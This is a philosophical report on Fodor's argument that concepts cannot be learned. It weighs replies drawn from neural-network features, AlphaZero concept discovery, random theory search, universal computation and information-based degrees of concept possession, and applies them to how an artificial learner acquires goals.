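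The argument seems to succeed for representations, but a concept must be usable in many different thoughts. NETtalk's hidden patterns only helped choose a sound. The network could not use them to think that some vowels are long, or to wonder whether a word has any. Shea applies the argument to all kinds of representations, including those that do not combine with others, so it does not by itself show that a network can acquire a concept.

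This gap is easy to close, at least for the block learner. The engineer could add a symbol, TIPPY, that applies to a block and the block beneath it whenever the trained unit's activity is above 0.5. The learner could then combine TIPPY with RED, "not", "all" and the rest. Nobody could have defined TIPPY in terms of RED, BLUE and ON, because two stacks with the same colours in the same order can differ in which block is heavier.

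### Changing the space of features

A network also changes which things count as similar. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, develop this into a general account of how people could learn radically new concepts. They picture a learner's features as the dimensions of a space, in which each object is a point and similar objects lie close together. Some concepts, such as HEIGHT, are dimensions, and others, such as GIRAFFE, are regions. These regions are usually convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

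Requiring natural concepts to be convex regions is useful, because a learner who knows that two animals are giraffes can infer that anything between them in the space is one too. But it also brings back Fodor's problem, because if the dimensions never change, the learner's first set of dimensions determines all the natural concepts it will ever have. So Clatterbuck and Gentry look for ways to change the dimensions.

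One way is principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the data vary most and uses it as a new dimension. In a sample of people and giraffes, height and weight rise together, so the method can replace both with a single dimension, which Clatterbuck and Gentry call "bulk". Nobody has to propose bulk as a hypothesis first, because the procedure calculates it from the data. A learner who starts with only this dimension may be unable to recover height and weight from it. The change therefore adds a new basis for comparison but removes some distinctions, since a tall, light animal and a short, heavy one may have the same bulk.

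Other methods change the space more drastically. If points lie on a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. The Isomap method unrolls the sheet, which moves those points far apart. Many groups that were convex in the old space are not convex in the new one, and Clatterbuck and Gentry count the two sets of natural concepts as incommensurate.

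Labels also allow a learner to distinguish groups that are not apparent from the data alone. Suppose that points on a plane within a distance of 1 from the origin are labelled A, and points more than 2 away are labelled B. No straight line separates the two groups. But if the learner adds a third dimension, z = x² + y², every A has a z of at most 1 and every B has a z above 4, so the plane z = 2 separates them.

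There is some evidence that labels have a similar effect on people. Clatterbuck and Gentry cite an experiment by Lupyan and colleagues in which people learned to approach one kind of alien and flee from another. The two kinds differed slightly in the shape of the base and a ridge on the head. People who also learned the made-up names "leebish" and "grecious" were faster and more accurate than those who didn't, although both groups of people saw the aliens equally often.

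Clatterbuck and Gentry also apply their account to counting, though only as a possibility. In a study by Livingstone and colleagues, monkeys learned to choose the larger of two arrays of up to 21 dots, and the later of two symbols in a list of 21, for matching amounts of juice. Their accuracy with dots fell as the numbers grew, as expected of approximate amounts, but their accuracy with symbols did not. They could also compare a symbol with an array the first time they had to. Children might similarly use number words to sharpen their sense of approximate amounts into a line of evenly spaced steps. Because the line continues towards greater numbers, they would not need to notice that each word means one more than the last, which Carey's account requires. The line would also suggest an answer to Rips's question of why the words do not start again.

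It is less clear that a new dimension increases what a learner can express. Write 1 for red and −1 for blue, and describe each stack of two blocks by the colours of its top and bottom. Stacks whose colours match are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and mixed stacks are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the matching stacks from the mixed ones. If we add the product of the two numbers as a third dimension, it is 1 for every matching stack and −1 for every mixed one. But the block learner could already state that two blocks match:

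(RED(x) ∧ RED(y)) ∨ (BLUE(x) ∧ BLUE(y)).

Clatterbuck and Gentry accept that a simple rule in a new space might be mathematically the same as a complicated rule in the old one. They answer that the consequences differ, because the learner treats the new dimension as basic and builds later concepts on it. That is a good reason to think the change matters, but it makes the later concepts easier to reach without necessarily making them new in expression. The fact that the learner never represented the new dimension beforehand doesn't show that it is new in expression either, since the same is true of most of what is in the learner's closure. A transformed space adds expressive power only when the learner could not have stated the new dimension using its old concepts, as with TIPPY but not matching colours.

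### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can immediately understand the simple features in these examples. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a harder case. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could identify many human chess concepts in its network after training, even though nothing in that training promoted human-like play. This result left open whether AlphaZero also had concepts that people lacked.

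Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for some. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented each one as a direction v in the space of the network's internal activity. To find a direction, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse sequences that it had considered. If z⁺ is the network's activity at some step of the chosen sequence and z⁻ its activity at the same step of a worse one, they required that

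v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, and looked for the v that met this condition with the smallest total size of its entries, which tends to leave most of them at zero. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues discarded most of them. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version, trained it on positions that exemplified a concept, and tested it on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

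Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts, three or four each. They solved puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The concepts were never named or described to them. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved. The largest gain was from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

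One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated it to the same square. This seemingly wasteful detour mattered several moves later, when AlphaZero could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead only because the pushed pawn had left Black's king exposed.

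Four people are too few to show much about how well such concepts can be taught, and the study had no control group that practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from priming the players to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas. The evidence that AlphaZero had the concepts is stronger than the evidence that the grandmasters learned them, because it includes the test with the earlier version of the network. That version also improved much more from training on examples of a concept than from training on other positions from AlphaZero's games.

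Another chess network shows a similar departure from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from its deeper layers. The drop shows that human concepts fit the deeper layers badly, but it does not identify concepts that would fit better, as Schut and colleagues tried to do.

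AlphaZero's makers did not specify the concepts that Schut and colleagues found. Whether those concepts are new in expression depends on whether they are new for a grandmaster or for AlphaZero. A grandmaster already has concepts of bishops, exposed kings and sacrifices, and Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play. The number of chess positions is also finite, so a person with unlimited time could in principle define any group of them by listing where the pieces stand, just as the block learner could list the ways of having equal numbers of up to ten blocks. For grandmasters, these concepts are therefore probably new in reach. AlphaZero began with no chess ideas of this kind to combine, and whether its concepts were available to it from the start depends on how one interprets its weights.

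### The fixed space of weights

The strongest objection to this reply is that a network can learn only what its design already allows. Rule and Piantadosi present this point as part of Fodor's case. A network's structure determines which weights it has and what values they can take. Each setting of the weights is a different hypothesis about how to get from inputs to answers. Training picks out a good setting from those that were possible before it began, so training adds nothing to what the network can learn.

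Sejnowski and Rosenberg describe learning in much the same way, as a search through "the space of all possible weights". By damaging their network, NETtalk, they estimated that each weight needed only about four bits of precision, which allows 16 values. At that precision, its 18,629 weights have 16¹⁸⁶²⁹ possible settings, a number with more than 22,000 digits. This space is finite, and training did not change it.

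The objection is right that structure limits learning. The block learner's single unit can learn to detect that the top block is heavier, but no pair of weights will make it active exactly when the two blocks weigh the same. As with the matching and mixed colours, no straight line separates the cases. A network with hidden units could separate them. Some networks add hidden units as they train, but this does not answer the objection, because the rule for adding them is also fixed, and the critic can redraw the space to include every network the rule could produce.

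A better answer is that a space of possible weights is not a hypothesis space, because the untrained NETtalk could not form any hypothesis about vowels. It had one setting of its weights, and with that setting no pattern of its activity stood for vowels. An engineer can describe in advance all the other settings the network might come to have, but the network cannot consider them as candidates, any more than Carey's indigo bunting can consider the possible positions of north.

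Shea does not discuss this objection, but draws a distinction that helps to answer it. In a trained network, patterns of activity carry the content, while the individual units and their connections explain how the patterns came to carry it. The objection depends on treating a list of possible arrangements of the units and connections as a list of contents that the network already has.

A critic can fairly reply that training looks a lot like hypothesis testing. At any moment NETtalk's weights amount to a guess about how English spelling works, the errors count against that guess, and the next setting of the weights is a revised guess. But Fodor's conclusion does not follow, because his learner has to frame each hypothesis using concepts it already has. NETtalk's next guess comes from adjusting the weights, and it may depend on a distinction that no earlier setting could represent. The network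 has to have a guess before the errors can count against it, but only a moment before, as with the dancer learning Maxwell's Rant.

The objection also proves too much. Every physical thing has a range of possible states. A brain has a vast but limited number of possible arrangements, and a blow to the head moves it from one to another. If every change within a fixed range only selects something that was already there, then the person who got a concept from the blow had it beforehand, and so did the block learner before the engineer gave it scales. Fodor did not want to say this, since he allowed that people could acquire concepts without learning them. A limit on what a system can become is different from a list of what it can now represent. (A critic might still argue that some systems can already represent everything they could ever compute, which is a matter for the section on universal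 computation.)

### Goals stated in learned features

The block learner can use TIPPY in goals as well as in predictions. It might aim to leave no tippy stacks on the table:

¬∃x ∃y (ON(x, y) ∧ TIPPY(x, y)).

This goal is new in expression, because the learner could not use its old concepts to tell which of two blocks was heavier. It also has a test that the learner can apply for itself, unlike the goal of making its teacher smile.

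This verdict depends on what the learner could do with the gripper's readings before training. If it could already put them into statements, such as "the reading for x is greater than the reading for y", then it could already have stated the goal, and TIPPY would be little more than an abbreviation. The goal is new in expression only if the readings reached the unit without being available as parts of the learner's thoughts. Much of the information from people's senses seems to be unavailable to their thoughts in the same way. For example, someone can recognise John and want to meet him again without being able to state anything about the measurements her visual system makes of his face.

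Learned features can also change the test for an old goal. Suppose an agent counts a goal as met when the outcome is close enough to a target in its feature space. If training unrolls that space like the Swiss roll, an outcome that used to be close to the target may now be far from it. The agent will then reject an outcome it once would have accepted, so it has a different goal even though the target is the same.

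The training objective still determines which features are worth forming. The engineer trained the unit to predict falls, so it became sensitive to differences in weight. If she had also painted the blocks green and yellow, training would not have made the unit respond to colour unless colour correlated with falling. NETtalk separated vowels from consonants because its makers scored it on sounds that differ in this way. On Shea's theory, the objective also helps determine what a feature represents, because a state's content depends on what the system's training was correcting it for.

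In AlphaZero, the objective also determines the ultimate goal. Schut and colleagues note that every plan has the same ultimate goal, the best available result, while intermediate goals, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board, vary with the position. A new concept gives AlphaZero new intermediate goals. One is to provoke a pawn move to expose the king later, but AlphaZero pursues this goal only in order to win.

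The block learner is different because the objective that produced TIPPY was to predict falls. The learner can predict a fall equally well whether its goal is to cause one or prevent one. Once it has the symbol, the learner might aim to clear the table of tippy stacks or to build as many as it can, and its training on falls favours neither. The choice depends on whatever selects its goals, and a routine that picked statements at random would sometimes choose one goal and sometimes the other.

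## The reply from random search

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that randomness is what lets a learner escape Fodor's circle. (Monte Carlo methods are calculations that rely on random samples.) If this is right, even a crude routine that picks goals at random might answer Fodor. Most replies to Fodor describe ways of learning other than hypothesis testing. Deigan grants, for the sake of argument, that all concept learning is hypothesis testing and that a learner has to think of a hypothesis before she can confirm it, and denies only that she must already have the concept to think of the hypothesis.

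### Doing something without being able to do it

Fodor held that anyone able to think of something as a C has the concept C, and Deigan accepts this. But Fodor also needs an assumption he never stated, that anyone who does something was able to do it. Without this assumption, thinking of a hypothesis about Cs does not show that a learner was able to think about Cs, or that she had the concept.

Luck casts doubt on the second assumption, that people are able to do whatever they in fact do, even though it seems obvious in cases like Annika sinking a putt. The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out in 1975 that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life without having the ability to hit it. In Deigan's example, Cindy draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and gets number 58. She had no way of choosing that ball, so she drew it without being able to draw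 it. If she puts it back and tries again, her chance of getting it is still one in 10,000.

Some philosophers defend the assumption. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, imagines a five-year-old, Susie, who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. The chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock seems to be one in a thousand. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because we already know that Susie has no control. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, adds that after a lucky bullseye it sounds right to say that the thrower was able to hit it on that throw, but still thinks the assumption is false. A bad player who never misses the board is sure to hit one of a million tiny regions on it, yet it would be an incredible boast to say beforehand that there is a particular region he can hit.

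This dispute is about what someone can do on a single occasion. Mandelkern agrees that one success does not show that a person can do something in general, and having a concept seems to be a general ability. Someone who has DOG can think about dogs at breakfast and again next week. Fodor could appeal to abilities that last for only one occasion, but then being able to think of something as a C is no longer obviously enough for having the concept. Deigan makes a similar point about the sense of "able" that means "managed to". In that sense, people would be able to think about bears only while they were doing so, and nobody believes that they lose the concept BEAR in between.

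### A program that learns about magnets

To use this gap in Fodor's argument, Deigan needs a learner that reaches its hypotheses by luck. Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, built one as a model of how children form theories. In one test, their program learned about ten objects: three magnets, five magnetic objects that were not magnets, like a paper clip, and two that were neither. The program received the facts about which objects interacted. Each magnet interacted with the other two magnets and all five magnetic objects, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs interacted.

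The program starts with a grammar, which is a set of rules for writing theories, but with no laws and no division of the objects into kinds. One rule adds a law, another ends the theory, and others fill the slots in each law. A slot can take a word for something observable, such as "interacts", or a symbol with no meaning yet, such as f or g. Every rule has a probability, and a theory's probability before any evidence is the product of the probabilities of the choices made in writing it. Longer theories take more choices, so they usually start out less probable.

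The program writes a first theory at random and then repeats four steps.

1. It replaces a randomly chosen part of its current theory with new material from the grammar. This can add a law, remove one or change a symbol.
2. It works out which objects the blank symbols should apply to. It starts with a random guess, then goes through the objects one at a time and tends to keep the changes that fit the data better.
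3. It compares the new theory with the old one, counting both fit and simplicity.
4. If the new theory is better, it replaces the old one. If it is worse, it still has some chance of replacing it.

When a change and its reversal are equally likely to come up, the probability of accepting a new theory T′ in place of the old theory T, given the data D, is

min(1, P(T′ | D) / P(T | D)).

If a new theory is a quarter as probable as the old one, the program accepts it a quarter of the time. This helps the program escape a theory that is better than all similar ones but still wrong. As the search goes on, the program becomes stricter by raising the ratio of the two probabilities to a higher and higher power. With a power of 2, it would accept the same theory only one time in sixteen.

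Suppose the program has reached a theory with one law,

interacts(x, y) ← f(x) ∧ f(y),

where ← means "if". The best it can do is to apply f to all eight objects that interact with anything. The law then implies that 28 pairs interact and is wrong about ten of them, since the five magnetic objects do not interact with one another. A random change might now add a law with another blank symbol:

interacts(x, y) ← f(x) ∧ g(y).

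The program can then apply f to the three magnets and g to the other five magnetic objects. If it also has a law that y interacts with x whenever x interacts with y, its theory fits all 45 pairs.

Ullman and colleagues ran the program 70 times, with 1,600 attempted changes each time. It found the right theory, or an equivalent one, in 50 runs and a partial theory in the other 20. Most often, it first put magnets and magnetic objects into one class and separated them later. Individual runs stayed at the same level for long periods and then improved suddenly.

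Some evidence suggests that children learn about magnets in a similar way. In the experiments in *Sticking to the Evidence?*, children made predictions in proportion to the probability of the rival theories, and after a decisive demonstration they mostly settled on the one theory that fitted everything they had seen. We would expect these proportions if each child had drawn a theory at random, with more probable theories more likely to be drawn. But the proportions do not show that a child who drew one theory could not think of the others.

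### When the learner comes to have the concept

Deigan imagines a child who learns as the program does. The child already divides things into magnets, which attract one another, and non-magnets, which nothing attracts. She has never thought of things that magnets attract but that do not attract each other. Then a random change adds such things to her theory, and she thinks of something as magnetic for the first time. In Deigan's view she does not yet have the concept MAGNETIC, because the thought came to her by luck, as ball 58 came to Cindy. We can suppose that nothing else she might have done at that moment would have led her to the thought.

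The new theory makes her observations more probable, so she accepts it. Her next changes start from a theory that includes MAGNETIC, so most of the theories she considers from then on will include it too. Once the search has settled, she can use the concept to explain and predict what happens around her. At that point she has the concept, and she has it because the evidence supported a hypothesis. Rule and Piantadosi note that Fodor left room for something like this in 1981, when he suggested that a complex concept might at first be available only as a hypothesis, and become available to reasoning and memory after the evidence had supported it.

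The child may generate the hypothesis by luck, but to test it she has to work out what it predicts, and this seems to require being able to think about magnetic things. Deigan answers with the example of Bob, a terrible golfer whose wild shot bounces off a tree and stops within a foot of the hole. Bob can make the putt from there and finishes one stroke under par, but he never had the ability to play the hole that well. Similarly, the child can test a hypothesis she reached by luck without having had the ability to come up with it.

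This seems less convincing than the case of the ball. While the child works out the predictions, she thinks about magnetic things repeatedly, and it is natural to say that she can now think about them. Deigan allows that some learners may gain the ability as soon as they have had the thought once. If the child is one of them, she has MAGNETIC before the evidence supports her hypothesis, though not before she generates it. The evidence would then explain why she keeps the concept but not how she got it.

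### Luck, rationality and the space of theories

Fodor counted only rational processes as learning, and a random change to a theory is not a response to evidence. Deigan replies that a rational process can have parts that are not themselves rational. If the observations had counted against the new theory, the child would probably have gone back to the old one. Randomness can also be a sensible policy. Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019) argues that access to a randomising device provably helps an agent with limited memory, even one that is otherwise ideal. Ullman and colleagues use random changes because there are infinitely many theories, and nothing in the current theory shows which change would improve it.

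A more serious worry is that the learner must represent all the theories before she can draw one, just as ball 58 was in the bag before Cindy reached in. Deigan answers that theories differ from the balls in this respect, because the program writes each theory when it needs it. A chess player can likewise make a series of legal moves without having represented that series beforehand. Also, being able to generate some theory doesn't imply being able to generate a particular one. Cindy is able to draw a ball, but it doesn't follow that she is able to draw ball 58.

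Ullman and colleagues concede a good deal to Fodor. They write that for an ideal learner, which weighs every possible theory at once, all the concepts are in a sense available from the start, and learning is "merely the changing of one's degree of belief in a theory". They add that a real learner, who has to search step by step, does discover new concepts. Deigan thinks they still concede too much. But the concession seems to apply only to the ideal learner. The mathematics assigns a probability to every theory, but no child works out infinitely many probabilities, and the program evaluates one change at a time.

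Fodor's argument from expressive power still stands. The grammar could produce the right theory of magnets before the search began, and luck does not change what it can produce. Deigan's reply shows that a learner can test a hypothesis without already having the concept, but not that her expressive power can grow.

The reply also does not cover deterministic learners, as Rule and Piantadosi point out. Suppose a second program uses the same grammar but tries the theories in a fixed order, from shortest to longest. Given the same data, it will always reach the same theory, so luck plays no part. Both programs might end up with the same theory of magnets, yet Deigan's argument would apply only to the random one. It would be strange if the order in which a program tried its candidates determined whether it had learned a concept. One could say that the second program was also unable to think of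 the theory until it had gone through thousands of others, but that argument would have to rest on the amount of searching, which the next section discusses, rather than on luck.

### Goals generated at random

Deigan's point about luck and ability applies to goals, even though the charge of circularity does not. Suppose the block learner can generate goals only by making random choices from a grammar, and that the goal of having every red block on a blue one takes twelve choices, each with four equally likely options. The chance of generating this goal in one attempt is 1/4¹², or about one in 17 million. At one attempt a minute, the learner would take about 32 years on average to generate it.

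If the learner happens to generate the goal, it has set itself a goal that it could not have set at will. Unless it stores the goal, it must rely on chance to generate it again. Storing the goal lets the learner return to it later in a single step, just as Cindy could produce ball 58 whenever she liked if she had put it in her pocket.

The third step of the argument about goals, that the learner could already represent every goal it adopts, is therefore ambiguous. It is true if "could already represent" means that the goal was in the learner's closure, but false if it means that the learner was able to come up with the goal. Only the second meaning would support the conclusion that the learner merely picked the goal from a stock it already had.

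The stored goal is newly within reach, because no search the learner could count on completing would have found it. Finding a goal at random is not enough to make it new in this sense. A goal that takes only three choices comes up about once in 64 attempts, or roughly once an hour, so it was already within reach. A learner that could have worked out the longer goal by reasoning would also gain little from finding it by luck.

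Random search produces no goal that is new in expression, because everything the grammar generates is a combination of the learner's primitives. The block learner could generate goals forever and never produce the general goal of having as many red blocks as blue ones. Adding blank symbols to the grammar does not by itself change this. The grammar could then produce "put an f block at the bottom of the stack", but this is not yet a goal, because the learner cannot tell whether it has succeeded until something settles which blocks are f.

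Observation can give the blank symbol a meaning. Ullman and colleagues regard their program as a very simple case of Carey's bootstrapping. *Hypothesis formation and testing in the acquisition of representationally simple concepts* (Oved, 2015) describes a similar process, in which a learner supposes that a hidden property explains why certain things are alike and gives that property a new mental name. The block learner might introduce a symbol for heaviness in this way after watching which stacks fall, and then try to put the heaviest block at the bottom. This goal has a good claim to be new in expression, but its novelty comes from the new symbol and the observations. A learner that tried the same theories in a fixed order could give the symbol the same meaning.

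The learner also needs a way to select which of the generated goals to keep. In the magnet program, selection depends on the data. Data can also rule out impossible goals, such as one that requires two blocks each to be on top of the other. But many possible goals will remain, and no observation will show that one of them is true.

An engineer could keep the program's acceptance rule and replace the probability of each theory with a score V for each goal:

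min(1, V(g′) / V(g)),

where g is the current goal and g′ the new one. The score might measure how quickly the learner is improving at the goal, or how much its teacher smiles. The search would work as before, but the result would depend on the engineer's choice of V. If two learners disagree about whether a paper clip is a magnet, at least one of them is wrong. If two learners with the same experience keep different goals because one has a score for improvement and the other a score for smiles, neither has made a mistake about the blocks.

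Deigan's answer about rationality is weaker when applied to goals. The child's use of chance was reasonable because she then tested the result against the evidence. A learner that tests its random goals against a score may be just as systematic, but it may want those goals only for the score and not for their own sake. If it has no score and keeps a goal purely by chance, it has no more reason for keeping the goal than a person has for a concept she got from a blow to the head.

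## The reply from universal computation and degrees of possession

Random search does not change a learner's expressive power, but Carey thinks some kinds of learning increase it. Rule and Piantadosi argue that people have no expressive power left to gain, because a human mind can already carry out any possible computation. They also hold that concepts can have parts that are not concepts, and that people possess concepts to different degrees. On this view, learning a concept means making it easier to select from all the concepts one could express. The same might be true of adopting a goal.

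### Minds that can carry out any computation

A system is universal if it can carry out every computation that any machine can. The British mathematician Alan Turing described one in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, and if the tape contains a description of another such machine, it computes what that machine would do.

Universal systems can be very simple. One of Rule and Piantadosi's examples is Rule 110, which works on a row of black and white squares that all change at once. Each square's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three squares can have eight colour combinations, so eight rules cover every case. With the right starting row, this process can carry out any computation.

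A new operation may make a universal system faster, but the system still cannot compute anything that it could not compute before. (This assumes the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that no step-by-step procedure can compute more than a Turing machine can.)

The block learner is not universal. It has no way to repeat a step until something happens, so it cannot state in general that there are as many red blocks as blue. Suppose an engineer gives it a notepad and lets it write and repeat its own instructions. It can then cross off one red block and one blue block at a time until a colour runs out. If both run out together, the numbers are equal. With unlimited paper the learner would be universal, and no further rule of this sort would let it state anything new.

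Rule and Piantadosi reason that if the mind is a computation, then concepts are computations too, and a universal mind can express all of them. They say that minds express goals, beliefs, desires and motor programs in the same way. Fodor asked how learning could give people concepts that they could not express before. If people's minds are universal, there are no such concepts, so learning must be something other than acquiring them.

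One reason to think people are universal is that Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Another is that people learn to use universal systems, such as programming languages, and can reason about what they will do. Rule and Piantadosi write that people provably could not do this unless they were universal themselves. That claim seems too strong, because a clerk who can only look up a rule, write a symbol and move to the next square can run a universal machine if she has enough paper. The system of clerk and paper is then universal, though the clerk alone may not be.

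Rule and Piantadosi say that people can devise and analyse computations, not just follow rules. This is good evidence that adults who have learned to program are computationally universal, but weaker evidence that two-year-olds are. If children become universal at some age, they gain expressive power at that age.

Memory makes a similar difference to transformers, the networks inside language models. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer that stores its numbers to limited precision is not universal, and cannot even do arithmetic in general. An agent made from such networks is universal if it also has a memory and some simple tools.

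### Turing on machines that learn

Turing (1950) discusses a paradox much like Fodor's. A machine seems unable to learn, because its rules of operation must settle how it will react to anything that could happen to it, and so cannot change. Rule and Piantadosi write that Turing dismissed this argument, but he accepted its premise, writing "This is quite true". He answered that learning changes other, lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal laws without changing the Constitution, which sets out how to make them.

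One of Turing's examples involves something like a goal. He imagines a machine with a built-in rule to carry out any command it has classed as well established. Its teacher says, "Do your homework now," and the machine records that the teacher said this. It has also recorded that everything the teacher says is true, so it classes the command as well established and starts its homework. The built-in rule has not changed and does not mention homework, but the machine now has an aim it did not have before.

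### Parts that are not concepts

Fodor's 1981 argument depended on the claim that most word-sized concepts have no parts, and his main evidence was that nobody could define them. Rule and Piantadosi agree that definitions have mostly failed. But a text file consists of bits, even though it does not usually consist of smaller text files. In the same way, the concept expressed by the verb "paint" might consist of computations that nobody has named, rather than concepts like SURFACE and BRUSH. Translating those computations into an English definition would then lose some of their content, which could explain why Fodor found a counterexample to every proposed definition.

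The argument is meant to apply to every concept. In Rule 110, every computation is an arrangement of black and white squares, so if DACHSHUND is a computation, some arrangement of squares expresses it. Rule and Piantadosi add that a mind must be able to tell DOG from CAT, which it could not do if neither had any structure. Someone might object that the mind could tell two identical symbols apart by keeping them in different places. Rule and Piantadosi answer that the symbol and its place would then make up the concept together, so the concept would still have parts.

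The argument shows that one can describe any concept as having parts, but not that a child builds the concept from those parts. Fodor could also repeat his point about neural networks, that such parts belong to an account of how the brain carries out a psychological process. Rule and Piantadosi reply that Fodor's own case for an inner language was a case for a language of computation, whose basic elements need not be concepts. If a learner can frame hypotheses with those elements, it can test one about paint without building it from other concepts.

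They concede that this does not answer Fodor's 2008 argument, which covered complex concepts as well as primitive ones. To that argument, they reply that possession of a concept comes in degrees.

### Chunking

Fodor set aside limits on memory and time. Rule and Piantadosi think this was a mistake, because he ended up discussing learners with unlimited memory and weak primitives, whereas people have limited memory and primitives that could hardly be stronger.

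Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, and a certain concept takes six. The mind has all six symbols but cannot form the concept from them directly. It can form each half from three symbols and give each half a name, then state the whole concept using the two names as symbols. Psychologists call this chunking. The mind can also chunk names. Five names that each stand for five symbols cover 25 of the original symbols, and another round of naming covers 125.

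Chunking works the same way for goals. If the block learner can hold only five symbols, it cannot adopt a six-symbol goal until it has named some of the goal's parts. Rule and Piantadosi count this as an increase in the expressive power of a mind with limited resources. In this report's terms, the goal is new only in reach. Fodor accepted in 1975 that learning a natural language could help people in much the same way, but he thought such practical limits were of little theoretical interest.

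### How much of *The Hobbit* a program possesses

Rule and Piantadosi measure possession in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits.

Their example is a set of word processors. *The Hobbit* has about 489,000 letters and digits. English is fairly predictable, so each character carries about 1.2 bits, and the whole text contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if somebody types it in, so nearly all of those bits have to come from the typist.

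Another program has a button that displays the whole book. The user only has to decide to press it, because the text must already be in the program. A third program has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, and the user has to press them in the right order. There are 19! (about 122 quadrillion) possible orders, so the user must supply log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. The last program has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences.

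For a concept c, let T(c) be the total information needed to specify it, and R(c) the information that the learner must still take in to select it. Then

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

If T for *The Hobbit* is 587,000 bits, the four programs compare as follows.

| Program | R, in bits | T − R, in bits | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0 | almost none |
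| A button for each sentence | about 52,393 | about 534,607 | 91% |
| A button for each chapter | about 57 | about 586,943 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the book | close to 0 | about 587,000 | almost all |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for ordering the sentences and conclude that the program possesses 94 per cent of the text. But 36,316 is the natural logarithm of 4,850 factorial, whereas their figure for the chapters uses base 2. Ordering the sentences takes about 52,393 bits, so the program possesses about 91 per cent of the text. The mistake does not affect their argument.

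All four programs have a keyboard, so they can produce the same texts. They have the same expressive power but possess *The Hobbit* to very different degrees.

Rule and Piantadosi's point is that selecting any concept takes information too. They do not claim that having a concept of *The Hobbit* means knowing the text by heart. R for CARBURETOR is zero while somebody is thinking about carburettors. For a learner that starts from only the simplest computations, R is about as large as T, and most of the information might come from a class on car repair. R can even be larger than T, which makes the degree of possession negative. For example, people who think of space and time as Newton did may need more information to understand relativity than the theory itself contains.

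Fodor distinguished learning a concept from changing one's beliefs about which concept fits the evidence. Rule and Piantadosi think this distinction is less sharp than he supposed. A hypothesis with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to select, so evidence that makes it more probable also makes it easier to select. By their measure, the learner then possesses the concept more fully. This avoids a problem with Deigan's appeal to luck, because a program that tries theories in a fixed order can also come to possess a concept more fully as it gets evidence.

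### The cost of picking a goal

The same arithmetic applies to goals. Suppose the block learner has a list of 10,000 goals and is equally likely to pick any of them. Picking a particular one takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If learning raises the probability of that goal to one half, picking it takes 1 bit. A learner that draws one goal a minute would take about a week, on average, to draw that goal before learning, and about two minutes afterwards.

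If the other 9,999 goals share the remaining probability equally, each now takes about 14.3 bits to specify, one more than before. Learning has made one goal much easier to pick and the others slightly harder.

The measure also helps to distinguish inventing a goal from picking one. In the previous section, the goal of having every red block on a blue one took twelve choices with four options each, or 24 bits. A learner that composes the goal from scratch, with no preference for any option, needs all 24 bits, so it possesses none of the goal beforehand. If the goal is on a ready-made list of 10,000, the learner needs only 13.3 bits and already possesses about 45 per cent of the goal. Once the goal's probability is one half, the learner possesses about 96 per cent. In all three cases the goal is in the learner's closure. The argument about goals treats them all as picking from a fixed stock,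 although the learner already possesses much more of the goal in the second case than in the first.

### Where the bits come from

When learning reduces the number of bits needed to specify a goal from 13.3 to 1, the other 12.3 bits must have come from somewhere. If an engineer wrote the goal's high probability into the program, those bits came from her. They could also have come from the learner's surroundings, such as a teacher's smiles.

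Turing noted that if rewards and punishments are the only signals, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of signals. He gave the example of a child who had to work out the poem "Casabianca" by a game of twenty questions, with a blow for every "no", and who would be hit many times. To single out one of 10,000 goals, the block learner might need 14 smiles or frowns, even if each ruled out half of the remaining goals. If the teacher smiled only at the right goal, the learner would need about 5,000 tries on average.

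The bits can also come from chance. Rule and Piantadosi point out that even a random choice needs a coin or a die to supply the information. If the learner draws a goal at random and stores it, its memory now holds 13.3 bits that nobody chose.

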